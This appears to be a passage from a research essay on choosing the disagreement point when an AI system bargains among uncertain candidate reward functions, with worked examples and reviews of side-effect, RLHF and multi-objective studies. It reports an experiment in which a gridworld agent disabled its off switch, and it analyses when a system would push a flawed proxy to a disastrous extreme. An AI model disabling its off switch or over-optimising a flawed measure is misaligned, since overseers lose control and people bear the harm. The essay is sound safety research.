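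Keeping the existing policy is sensible when that policy is tolerable. If the system can't find a change that is acceptable under every plausible reading of its goal, it doesn't have enough information to justify one, and people can use the delay to supply more. This argument is much weaker when the existing policy is harmful. With Extreme in place and a 99 per cent credence that wellbeing is the intended reward, the bargain still leaves Extreme in place, because no change is acceptable under R1. Longer lists of candidates make such deadlock more likely, since a change has to satisfy all of them.

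The designer could end the deadlock by allowing each candidate to fall slightly below its status-quo score, but someone would then have to decide how large a loss of smiles corresponds to a tolerable loss of wellbeing. That decision sets an exchange rate between the candidates, and the Nash product was supposed to make such a rate unnecessary.

### Which candidates the present favours

The status-quo point gives more weight to candidates that score the present highly. In the example, this favours R2. If Current scored (9, 6) instead of (6, 9), the chance of Extreme would be 7/396, seven times as high, with the same credences and frontier.

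The bias is more worrying when a faulty measure produced the present policy. Suppose earlier training had already pushed the system towards smiles, so the present policy scored (200, -20). Modest is no longer eligible, since it would reduce R1's score from 200 to 10. The ceiling on the chance of Extreme is now 27.3 per cent and the floor is 19.2 per cent, so the bargain selects Extreme with a probability of about 23 per cent. R2's expected score rises from -20 to -15.6, which counts as a gain, but most of the damage from the faulty measure remains.

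Whether the bias is acceptable therefore depends on how the present policy came about. An experienced operator's habits may reflect considerations that no candidate fully captures, which is a reason to abandon them only for a clear improvement. If the policy came from optimising one of the candidates, it gives that candidate an unjustified advantage. The designer should also fix d before the new system can influence it, since a system might benefit from deliberately worsening the status quo.

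### Robots that compare rewards with a reference point

Experiments with robots that are uncertain about their reward provide fairly direct evidence on these choices, although the robots use cautious rules other than the Nash product. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Their method gives similar probability to possible reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour in the training environment.

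The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot travels to a target. The training maps contain dirt and grass, and lava appears only in the test maps. The written reward doesn't cover lava, so the reward functions that remain plausible assign it different values. The robot samples some of these functions and plans for the worst one in the sample. In the experiments, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

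An appendix explains why this kind of planning needs a reference point. Take two actions, and shift the features so that the second action scores zero under every reward function. If even one sampled reward function prefers the second action, the first has a negative score in its worst case, so the robot picks the second. Shifting the features so that the first action scores zero can reverse the choice. The zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards mean something only relative to a reference. They therefore subtract a reference value c_i from each reward function's score and choose the trajectory ξ (the robot's whole path) by

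$$\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\,\bigl(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)-c_i\bigr)$$

where φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features and w_i holds reward function i's weights. This has the same form as the egalitarian bargaining solution, with c_i as the disagreement value.

They compared three choices of c_i:

- **Initial state.** Each reward function gives the starting state a score of zero. The robot tends to stay where it is when the reward functions disagree strongly.
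- **Training feature counts.** The reference is the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produced in training. The robot tries to reproduce those features when in doubt.
- **Log normaliser.** The reference is log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ, taken over all trajectories. It measures how much reward is available in total under reward function i.

The training feature counts did best. The researchers thought this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path much like the ones available in training, even with lava on the map. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. They ran this preliminary comparison to pick a planner for the main experiment. Whether the planner chose the worst reward function separately at each time step or once for the whole trajectory had a larger effect, and choosing it at each step was more robust.

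For a designer, the training feature counts are a version of the policy in use, scored in the environment where people tested it. They are a good reference only while similar behaviour remains possible. If a flood closes the usual roads, a delivery robot may be unable to match its old scores. The egalitarian rule can still choose the least bad option, but under the Nash product, step 5 would rule out every option. Scoring the old policy again under the new conditions fixes this.

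The log normaliser doesn't work in the Nash product, because subtracting it turns a trajectory's score into the logarithm of a probability, as noted in the appendix. When there are finitely many trajectories, that logarithm is never above zero, so no trajectory would count as a gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of cautious planning. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too.

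### Measuring performance against a demonstrator

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) tested a less extreme form of caution in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted sum of a policy's average performance across the possible reward functions (weight λ) and its average performance in the worst few per cent of cases (weight 1 − λ). It ignores risk when λ = 1 and considers only the worst cases when λ = 0.

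BROIL has two versions. The robust version measures performance by a policy's score. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's score under the same reward function, so it measures gains from a status-quo point. If only recordings of the demonstrator are available, the method estimates the demonstrator's score under each reward function from the average features in the recordings.

The test used a small grid of white and red squares with an exit in one corner. A single demonstration stayed on white squares, so it didn't show how bad red squares are or whether a robot starting elsewhere should cut across them. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with this demonstration and defined the bad cases as the worst 5 per cent.

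At λ = 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red squares completely, while the robust version took a shortcut through one. Some of the sampled reward functions also penalize white squares. These are among the robust version's worst cases, and a shorter route scores better under them. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's score, and the demonstrator also had to cross white squares, so its worst cases are instead the reward functions that make red much worse than white. As λ rose, the baseline-regret version became more likely to take the shortcut. At λ = 1, the two versions chose the same policy, because subtracting the demonstrator's score changes every policy's average by the same amount.

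So the reference point changed which risks the robot avoided, even though the possible rewards and their probabilities stayed the same. The baseline-regret policy also tracked the demonstrator's results more closely across the sampled rewards. This is desirable if the demonstrator was competent. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which measuring against a baseline policy was the better choice when the baseline was good.

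The BROIL experiments also included an older method, LPAL, which tries to outperform the demonstrator while assuming that an adversary picks the reward function. LPAL always avoided red squares, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's features exactly, and its partly random behaviour didn't always reach the exit quickly. BROIL beat LPAL on both average performance and risk. This fits the earlier concern about long lists of candidates, because protecting against every conceivable reward leaves little room to depart from the status quo.

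In BROIL, the demonstration helps determine the probabilities of the reward functions as well as the baseline. If a Nash bargain used the demonstration in both ways, it could doubly favor a candidate reward function that assigns the demonstrator a high value, by giving it a higher credence and a higher disagreement value.

### Reference models in language-model training

Developers of language models often have an obvious status quo. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to score higher on a learned reward model, and they keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage as a reference. The training objective subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which measures how much their output probabilities differ.

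*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes RLHF as combining the preferences of the reward and the reference model through a weighted geometric average of probabilities. The reference model therefore resembles an additional party to the bargain more than a disagreement point. The penalty for diverging from it limits how much the outputs change but doesn't set a minimum score for any candidate reward function.

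Suppose a reference model follows Extreme 0.1 per cent of the time and Modest otherwise, and developers train it on the average of R1 and R2. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each option's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The chance of Extreme rises to 87 per cent with β = 50 and to 7.5 per cent with β = 100. If developers instead used the reference model's scores as the disagreement point, the chance would stay at 0.1 per cent, because this model is already on the frontier.

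Developers can also use several reward models and combine them cautiously. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) blends the score from a main reward model with the worst case over a set of others, which in one setup consisted of three models trained from different random seeds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes taking the lowest score in the set, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, together with the usual KL penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives these approaches as limits or approximations of one formula. For a list of candidates with credences p_i, its cautious form is

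$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

Where each reward's zero is set also affects the choice here. Adding a constant b to candidate i's scores has the same effect as multiplying its credence by exp(−b/β) and rescaling. With β = 1, a shift of three points changes the relative credence by a factor of about 20. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers has no natural zero, since only the differences between its scores affect its predictions.

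Developers could remove this arbitrariness by subtracting each reward model's average score for the reference model's answers. The reference model would then fully serve as a status-quo point, and this only requires scoring a sample of its outputs. Developers would still have to decide whether to subtract one average for all prompts or a separate one for each prompt. Separate averages measure gains on each kind of request, but they bring back the difficulties of holding many small bargains instead of one.

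### A new bargain at every training step

Some training methods use Nash bargaining with the current parameters as the fallback. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-MTL, a method for training one network on several tasks. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's errors on that task, and a gradient g_i, which indicates how changes in the parameters affect that loss. Simply adding the gradients lets the task with the largest gradient dominate.

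In Nash-MTL, the tasks bargain over each small update Δθ, whose length has a fixed limit. A task's gain is g_i·Δθ, the approximate rate at which the update reduces its loss. Disagreement means making no update. The solution, up to its overall length, is

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{g_i\cdot\Delta\theta}$$

Each task's weight is the reciprocal of its gain, which matches the earlier rule of credence divided by gain when the credences are equal. For two tasks, the method amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds unequal bargaining weights, which could serve as credences, and treats disagreement as keeping the current parameters and ending training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes the same zero point in its account of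 Nash-MTL.

In the original tests on ten simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window, a single Nash-MTL model succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The success rate was 90 per cent with a separate model for each task and 49 per cent with an ordinary shared model.

Navon and colleagues also proved that every loss falls steadily until training approaches a point where no small update can help all the tasks. The proof assumes smooth losses, exact gradients, and step sizes below a limit that depends on the weights. It also assumes that, until training reaches such a point, the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that no task's gradient is a combination of the others. This excludes identical tasks, such as candidate reward functions that agree on all the training data. Their gradients are the same there, which leaves nothing to bargain over. To use the method, a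 designer would need situations in which the candidates disagree.

### How Nash-MTL fared with language models

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL and eight other ways of combining objectives on language models. They looked for cases in which one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. They tested Nash-MTL on models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the models learned to solve problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

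The results varied by model:

| Model | Accuracy during training on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | Started at 0.48, peaked at 0.53 to 0.58, and ended at 0.38 to 0.46 under every method except one called PAMA |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Fell by at least 0.10 from its peak under all nine methods except PAMA |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | No interference, except under a plain weighted sum |

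Nash-MTL was therefore among the methods that left the instruction-tuned model less accurate than before training. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, it averaged 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.67 for following constraints and 0.96 for conciseness. A plain weighted sum scored 0.72, 0.69 and 0.90. Nash-MTL's helpfulness also varied far more between three repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.03. (Helpfulness here was only a count of words, up to 150.)

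Part of the explanation is that practical training doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Lu and Jiang estimated gradients from sampled answers, solved for the weights approximately and used a fixed learning rate. An individual update could therefore lower an objective that should rise in theory.

The moving disagreement point makes such errors persist. When an update reduces accuracy, the next bargain starts from the reduced level, and the formula does nothing to recover the loss. Thirty successive losses of 1 per cent compound to 26 per cent, although no more than 1 per cent is counted as at stake in any single bargain.

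Other results from the study suggest that checking individual steps isn't enough. Lu and Jiang proved that a small update improves an objective, to a first approximation, when answers that score higher overall also tend to score higher on that objective. With the weighted sum on the base Qwen2.5 model, this relationship was negative for fewer than 1 per cent of the MATH-500 training prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. They attribute the mismatch to their result covering only a single update. The objectives' gradients also rarely pointed in opposing directions.

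The conciseness reward may have added to the problem because it had a moving status quo built in. The model earned it for answers shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the standard became stricter as answers shrank. On the instruction-tuned model, average length fell from 530 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 90 and 340 under all methods except PAMA.

The researchers wanted all of these objectives, but at most one candidate reward function is the intended one, so applying the results to candidates is an inference. Losses accumulate the same way in both cases.

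### Fixing the point for a whole training run

The alternative is to measure d once and keep it. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, do this in two phases. The first phase assigns each objective its own block of the network's parameters and adjusts that block to reduce the objective's loss, until changing any one block alone would not reduce its objective's loss much further. The second phase uses the losses at that point as fixed disagreement values while maximising an approximate Nash product. The method beat several established optimisers on a small network that solves a physics equation. Its disagreement point comes from a competition between the objectives rather than a policy that people have used, but the second phase would work with either.

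Enforcing a minimum at every step is awkward in practice, so Foglia and colleagues replace each gain with a smooth quantity that stays positive even when the true gain is negative. They also add a small constant inside the logarithm. If a candidate falls far below its disagreement value, the constant dominates and the objective barely changes as that candidate's score drops further, so training does almost nothing to raise it. In a safety setting, the designer should therefore also check every candidate's actual score against d.

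A fixed disagreement point also protects only the level of performance that existed when it was measured. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model started at an accuracy of 0.48, so its later decline would have counted as a violation. The base model started at 0.02, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.36 would still have been allowed.

A designer can deal with this by saving copies of the model during training and moving d up to a saved copy's scores whenever every candidate rates that copy at least as highly as d. The values in d then always come from a single real model and never fall, but the final bargain depends on which improvements came first. In the worked example, moving d from Current to a copy that scores (6.5, 9.9) makes the bargain select Modest for certain, while moving it to a copy that scores (9.9, 9.1) raises the chance of Extreme from 0.25 to 0.40 per cent.

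## Using inaction as the disagreement point

The inaction point consists of the score each candidate reward function assigns when the system does nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention doing nothing as a natural choice for moral theories, and as an example of a point that comes from outside the list of options. Adding a terrible policy to the list therefore doesn't move the point. A designer can also use it for a new task, which has no existing policy to measure. The difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing.

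### Three meanings of doing nothing

Much of the work on this question comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI system makes to its surroundings while pursuing a task. Researchers in that field have used three definitions of inaction:

- **Never switched on.** Armstrong and Levinstein, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the system on.
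- **Idle from the start.** People put the system in charge, but at every step it takes an action that has no effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this definition in experiments.
- **Idle from now on.** The system has acted up to the present and then stops. Researchers call this stepwise inaction because they recalculate it at every step.

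Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an idle system can influence its surroundings just by being there, so having an idle system is different from having no system.

Each definition gives a different disagreement point d. Suppose a system takes over a greenhouse's heating for a week. One candidate reward function gives a point for each night the plants stay warm, and the other subtracts a point for each unit of energy used. Without the system, the gardener would heat the greenhouse on six nights, using two units a night. The system can heat it on all seven nights using one unit a night, which scores (7, -7).

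| Meaning of inaction | What happens | d |
|---|---|---|
| Never switched on | The gardener heats the greenhouse on six nights | (6, -12) |
| Idle from the start | The gardener has gone home and the heating stays off | (0, 0) |
| Idle from now on, after three nights | The system has heated three nights and the heating then stays off | (3, -3) |

Heating every night scores higher than never switching the system on under both candidate reward functions, so it is eligible when inaction is the disagreement point. It is ineligible with either of the other disagreement points, because leaving the heating off uses less energy.

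In the worked example, Idle's score of (0, 0) is for a system that takes over and then does nothing. If people would keep following Current without the system, never switching it on scores (6, 9), the same as the status-quo point.

People may also improve on the present without help from an AI system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the value of never deploying an agent as the threshold between benefit and harm. In its example, the world is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, and people have already moved the state close to the designer's favourite square. At each step, they have an 80 per cent chance of moving it one square closer. The value without an agent is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from the progress people would still make. If a designer assumed the state would stay where it started and used 4.1 as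 the disagreement value, a system that scored 5 would count as a gain, although people would have done better without it.

### How the result responds to a worse disaster

With d = (0, 0) and equal credences, the bargain gave Extreme a chance of about 4 per cent. If Extreme scores −S under R2 instead of −100, the chance becomes

$$q=\frac{5}{10+S}-\frac{5}{990}$$

or zero if this is negative. At an R2 score of -500 the chance is about 0.5 per cent, and from -980 downwards it is zero. At -10,000, the bargain therefore selects Modest for certain. Replacing Modest with Extreme would then cost R2 10,010 points, so a chance of one in a thousand would cost R2 slightly more than its entire gain of 10 while raising R1's score only from 10 to about 11.

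The higher the credence in R1, the lower Extreme must score under R2 before its chance reaches zero. If that credence is 90 per cent, Extreme must score -8,900 or lower.

The expected-reward rule also stops selecting Extreme when Extreme's R2 score falls below -980, but for any milder disaster it selects Extreme with certainty. Under the bargain, R2's expected score is never below its score for Idle, regardless of the disaster's severity.

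This response depends on R2's disagreement value staying at 0 while Extreme gets worse, and on at least one candidate penalising the disaster. If Extreme poisoned a river and neither R1 nor R2 included rivers, the chance would remain 4 per cent. Adding a candidate that scored Idle 0, Modest 10 and Extreme -10,000 because of the river would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent or less, even if that candidate had a credence of one in a million. Step 5 lets an improbable candidate have this much influence, which can also prevent the system from doing anything useful.

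### How one improbable candidate can block every improvement

Suppose a third candidate, R3, penalises energy use. It has a credence of 1 per cent, and R1 and R2 share the rest equally. R3 scores Idle 0, Modest -1, Current -2 and Extreme -5. Every policy except Idle scores below R3's disagreement value of 0, and so does any lottery that gives one of them positive probability, so only Idle is eligible.

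R3's low credence makes no difference, because credences are used only at step 6, after step 5 has discarded the alternatives. If R3's credence were exactly zero, it would be removed from the list, and the chance of Extreme would jump back to 4 per cent. The veto therefore brings back the minimum rule's over-conservatism, although the Nash product itself is much less cautious.

The inaction point is especially prone to this problem because Idle is the best policy under many plausible candidates, likely including any that counts only energy, wear on equipment or disturbance to the surroundings. R3 doesn't cause this problem when the designer measures from the status quo, because its disagreement value is then -2 and Modest uses less energy than Current.

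Longer lists make a veto more likely. If each candidate had an independent 1 per cent chance of scoring a good policy below Idle, a list of 100 candidates would block that policy 63 per cent of the time, and a list of 500 would block it 99 per cent of the time.

### Ways to limit the veto

The simplest remedy is to drop every candidate whose credence is below a threshold, such as 2 per cent. This removes R3, but it would also remove an improbable candidate that took the poisoned river into account. A threshold also makes the result depend on how the designer divides the list. For example, a candidate with a credence of 3 per cent would stay, but it would be dropped if the designer split it into two near-identical versions with 1.5 per cent each.

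Whether dropping a candidate is safe depends on why its credence is low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a system that must limit the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Trusting the theory that predicts the most harm gives a guarantee but ignores how plausible that theory is. They therefore multiply each theory's predicted harm by its plausibility and rely on the theory with the highest result. They prove that, with enough independent data, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

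The proof works because the data increasingly favour the true theory over its rivals. Training data can't favour one candidate reward function over another if both fit the data equally well. A credence of 1 per cent may then reflect only a preference for simple explanations, and the intended reward may be complicated.

A small allowance below d, which could end a deadlock under the status quo, can also overcome a veto. Lowering R3's disagreement value to -2 makes Modest eligible and returns the chance of Extreme to about 4 per cent. Giving R1 and R2 the same two-point allowance raises that chance to about 4.8 per cent. The allowance weakens both the veto and the protection against real harm, and its size again implies an exchange rate between the candidates.

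Marklund and colleagues offer a possible scale, although they designed it for grading catastrophes. They define orthogonal value as the expected score of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to what people want, such as states drawn at random. The drop from the value without an agent to orthogonal value represents losing what people have built up and other favourable conditions. By extension, a designer could let each candidate lose the same small fraction of its own drop. An allowance of 2 per cent makes Modest eligible if R3's drop is 100 points, but not if it is 10 points. The allowance should cover the whole period of use, because small losses add up if the system receives a new allowance at every decision.

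Bundling several decisions into one bargain lets a candidate's gain from one decision offset its loss from another. Suppose the system could also switch to slower, more efficient computers, which would raise R3's score by 3 and lower R1's and R2's by 1 each. If the two decisions are bargained over separately, R3 vetoes Modest, and R1 and R2 veto the switch. Modest and the switch together score (9, 9, 2), which is better than Idle for all three candidates.

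Bundling gives up a point of smiles and a point of wellbeing for a candidate that is 99 per cent likely to be wrong. It also relies on the repayment happening, and it can't help with a candidate that rates Idle above every combination of actions.

When people are available, asking them is better than any of these adjustments. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high side-effect penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. A veto from an improbable candidate reward function could be treated as the same sign, since a person may easily confirm, for example, that saving energy was never the goal.

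### Experiments with sushi and vases

The side-effects experiments show how the choice of reference point changes a system's behaviour, although the systems in them do not bargain. Each system earns a reward for its task, minus a penalty for how far the present state is from a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks.

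The table shows results for a relative reachability penalty, which measures how much harder it is, on average, to reach other states from the current state than from the baseline. This version counts delays as well as permanent losses.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish from the customer | Kept the vase safe |
| Idle from the start | Left the dish alone | Saved the vase, then put it back on the belt |
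| Idle from now on | Left the dish alone | Kept the vase safe |

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish away because eating it is a permanent change, a behavior called interference. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent collected its 50 points and then returned the vase to the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This behavior is called offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

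Interference can also occur when a bargain uses the starting state as d. If one candidate counts uneaten dishes, its disagreement value is calculated as if the dish survives, so the bargain rules out leaving the customer alone. With inaction as the disagreement point, the customer eats the dish by default, so leaving the customer alone is allowed.

But using inaction as the disagreement point doesn't remove the incentive to interfere. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) defines this incentive formally: it exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of the additional reward than the baseline policy does. By this definition, a Nash product creates an incentive to interfere whenever some policy does better than inaction under every candidate reward function, because inaction has a product of zero. The system will avoid interfering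 with other people only if some candidate counts interference as a loss.

Offsetting results from penalizing differences from the baseline. The agent put the vase back because it was penalized for a difference that was an improvement. Bargaining is based on each candidate's gain, so the agent has no reason to undo an improvement unless a candidate rewards resemblance to the baseline.

In another of the 2018 experiments, the agent could disable its off switch. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the reachability penalty counted only lost opportunities, but not when it counted new opportunities too. A Nash bargain treats gains as good, so it protects an off switch only if some candidate reward function rewards preserving it or the designer excludes policies that disable it.

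### Recalculating inaction at every step

The 2018 experiments favoured stepwise inaction, but the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends measuring inaction from the start. In its main example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

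*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious case, in which a car has accelerated and will hold its speed if the system does nothing. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. Hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome, so the stepwise penalty gives the system no reason to stop.

Recalculating d at every step can lead to a worse bargain than fixing it at the start. Suppose a car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the system stops it. One candidate reward function counts punctuality and the other counts safety. Running the light scores (10, -100), stopping scores (9, 5), and leaving the car parked at the start would have scored (0, 0). If d is the outcome when the system does nothing from now on, d = (10, -100). Stopping gives the punctuality candidate one point less than d, so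 it is ineligible, and the car hits the pedestrian. If d is instead the outcome of leaving the car parked, d = (0, 0) and the bargain selects stopping.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise version because it penalizes the effects of an action only once and does not penalize inaction. These advantages matter for a penalty that accumulates over time, but not for a bargain over whole policies.

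Measuring from the very start can also cause problems if the system runs for years. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that reversing old changes may harm people who have since made decisions based on them. They discuss a compromise in which the system compares a plan for a limited period with doing nothing throughout that period. When bargaining, the designer could likewise set d once at the start of each journey or task.

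### Penalties that stop all action

Lindner and colleagues describe another form of over-conservatism. In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movement can eventually change the weather, so almost any action takes the world far from the baseline. A strong penalty then stops the system from acting at all, and a weak one may allow serious harm. If a designer lowers the penalty in fixed steps, the system may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this tuning problem by adjusting the penalty's strength during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

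A Nash bargain has no penalty to tune, and a change in the weather matters only if it alters some candidate's expected score. But the veto can cause a similar jump. The system stays idle when R3 is on the list, but accepts a 4 per cent chance of Extreme if R3 is left out.

Bargaining is better than a general penalty on change at distinguishing harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose control system is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A candidate reward function that accounted for toxicity would rank the oxygen process higher. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) similarly describes balancing several ethical theories as a way to limit a system's impact according to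 what matters to people. However, a general penalty on change can discourage harms that no candidate accounts for, which have no effect on a bargain.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

If a system is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. Lindner and colleagues add that measuring inaction from the start doesn't help if the system took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2018. A driving agent on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome was already a crash.

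This problem carries over to bargaining. If Idle scored -300 under both R1 and R2, the bargain would select Extreme for certain, since even Extreme would score 200 points higher than inaction under R2. A system that made people dependent on it would weaken the protection in the same way, because its inaction would then hurt them.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent when the default is bad. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that it should still represent what happens by default, because the agent did not cause those outcomes. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should represent a safe policy. The default makes sense for a penalty meant to cover only a system's own effects. In a bargain, the disagreement point d sets the lowest score that the designer will accept for each candidate, so a safe policy is the better choice.

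For a car, this could mean slowing down and pulling over. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to use an agent that always hands the decision to a person as the reference. This suits tasks where someone is ready to take over. Lindner and colleagues caution that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. The designer also has to test how well the fallback works. If it fails more often than expected, d will be too high, and step 5 may rule out policies that are actually better than the fallback.

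## Using the worst outcome as the disagreement point

The status-quo and inaction points both let a single candidate reward function rule out policies that nearly every other candidate favours. The worst-case point prevents this by setting each candidate's disagreement value to the lowest score it assigns to any policy in a stated set, so that no policy in the set falls below it. The designer doesn't need an existing policy to measure or a definition of doing nothing, but the bargain loses most of its protection against Extreme.

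### Two versions of the worst case

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the minimum over either every available policy or only the policies on the Pareto frontier. In the worked example, the minimum over every policy is d = (0, -100), because Idle scores 0 under R1 and Extreme scores -100 under R2. Idle is not on the frontier, where the lowest R1 score is Modest's 10, so the frontier minimum is (10, -100).

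The values in d usually come from different policies, and no policy in the example scores (0, -100). The disagreement point exists only if every candidate's scores have a lower limit. A candidate that subtracts one point for each unit of suffering has no worst score if there is no limit to how much suffering there could be.

### Why no candidate has a veto

With the full worst-case point, every policy passes step 5, because none can score below the minimum. R3, the energy-saving candidate with a credence of 1 per cent, therefore no longer blocks every policy except Idle, as it did under the inaction point. R3's lowest score is -5, for Extreme, so d is now (0, -100, -5) and Modest gives R3 a gain of 4. The bargain selects Extreme with a probability of 49.0 per cent and Modest otherwise. Without R3, the probability of Extreme would be 49.5 per cent, so a candidate with little credence now has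 little influence.

Step 6 still gives each candidate a limited veto, because a policy that is the worst for any candidate has a Nash product of zero. This hardly matters when the designer allows lotteries. For example, the candidate that defeated the minimum rule has a credence of one in a million and scores Idle at 0 and every other policy at -1. Adding it to R1 and R2 gives Idle a chance of only about 1 in 100,000. Without lotteries, however, adding it makes every policy's product zero, because Idle gives R1 no gain and the other policies give the new candidate none. The formula then can't choose between the policies.

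*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for using a worst-case benchmark. It treats the Nash product as a measure of social welfare and reports that, without such a benchmark, no measure can satisfy three of the axioms used to justify the Nash product. But it also describes the benchmark as the default option that people give up when they agree, which could also be the status quo. The argument therefore supports having a benchmark more than it supports setting that benchmark at the worst outcome.

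### The severity of the disaster has no effect

With d = (0, -100) and equal credences, the formula for the chance of Extreme gives

$$q=\frac{\tfrac12(10+100)}{110}-\frac{\tfrac12(10-0)}{990}=\frac{49}{99}$$

This is about 49.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the inaction point and 0.25 per cent under the status-quo point. The expected scores are 500 for R1 and -44 for R2.

If Extreme scores -10,000 under R2 instead of -100, the chance is still 49/99. R2's disagreement value falls to -10,000 as well, so Modest's gain under R2 rises to 10,010 points, which is exactly what R2 loses if Extreme replaces Modest. For any score of -S that makes Extreme R2's worst policy, the S cancels:

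$$q=\frac{p_1(10+S)}{10+S}-\frac{10\,p_2}{990}=p_1-\frac{p_2}{99}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, the chance is zero. At -10,000, R2's expected score is about -4,944. In the same case, bargaining from the inaction point selects Modest with certainty.

The Goodhart effect has returned, because the chance that the system pushes the flawed measure to its extreme now depends almost entirely on the credence in that measure. If the credence in R1 is 90 per cent, the chance of Extreme is 89.9 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the chance is 9.1 per cent, whereas bargaining from the inaction point selects Modest for certain. The expected-reward rule, which this bargain was meant to improve on, stops choosing Extreme once Extreme's R2 score falls below -980, so the bargain is more dangerous than that rule for the most severe disasters.

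A fairness property of the Nash solution helps explain this. When the available scores form a convex set, each of M equal parties gets at least 1/M of the largest gain it could obtain, a result cited in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024). R1's largest gain over the worst case is 1,000, so it must get at least 500, and only Extreme can produce that many smiles. With inaction as the disagreement point, R2's veto limits the chance of Extreme to 1 in 11. R1's largest eligible gain is then 100, so it is guaranteed only 50.

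This guarantee makes sense for people with equal claims. But at most one candidate is the intended reward function, and a mistaken candidate has no claim to half of what it could obtain.

Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes almost no difference, since it gives Extreme a 49.7 per cent chance. A better compromise policy would help much more. If Modest scored at least 500 under R1 instead of 10, the Nash bargain would select it with certainty, however bad Extreme was.

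The earlier precautions about lotteries are also weaker here. Applying step 5 to every policy that a lottery might select has no effect, because every policy passes. Banning lotteries leads to Modest, because Extreme is R2's worst policy and so has a product of zero. But adding one policy that scores (0, -102) makes Extreme win.

### How policies nobody would choose change the result

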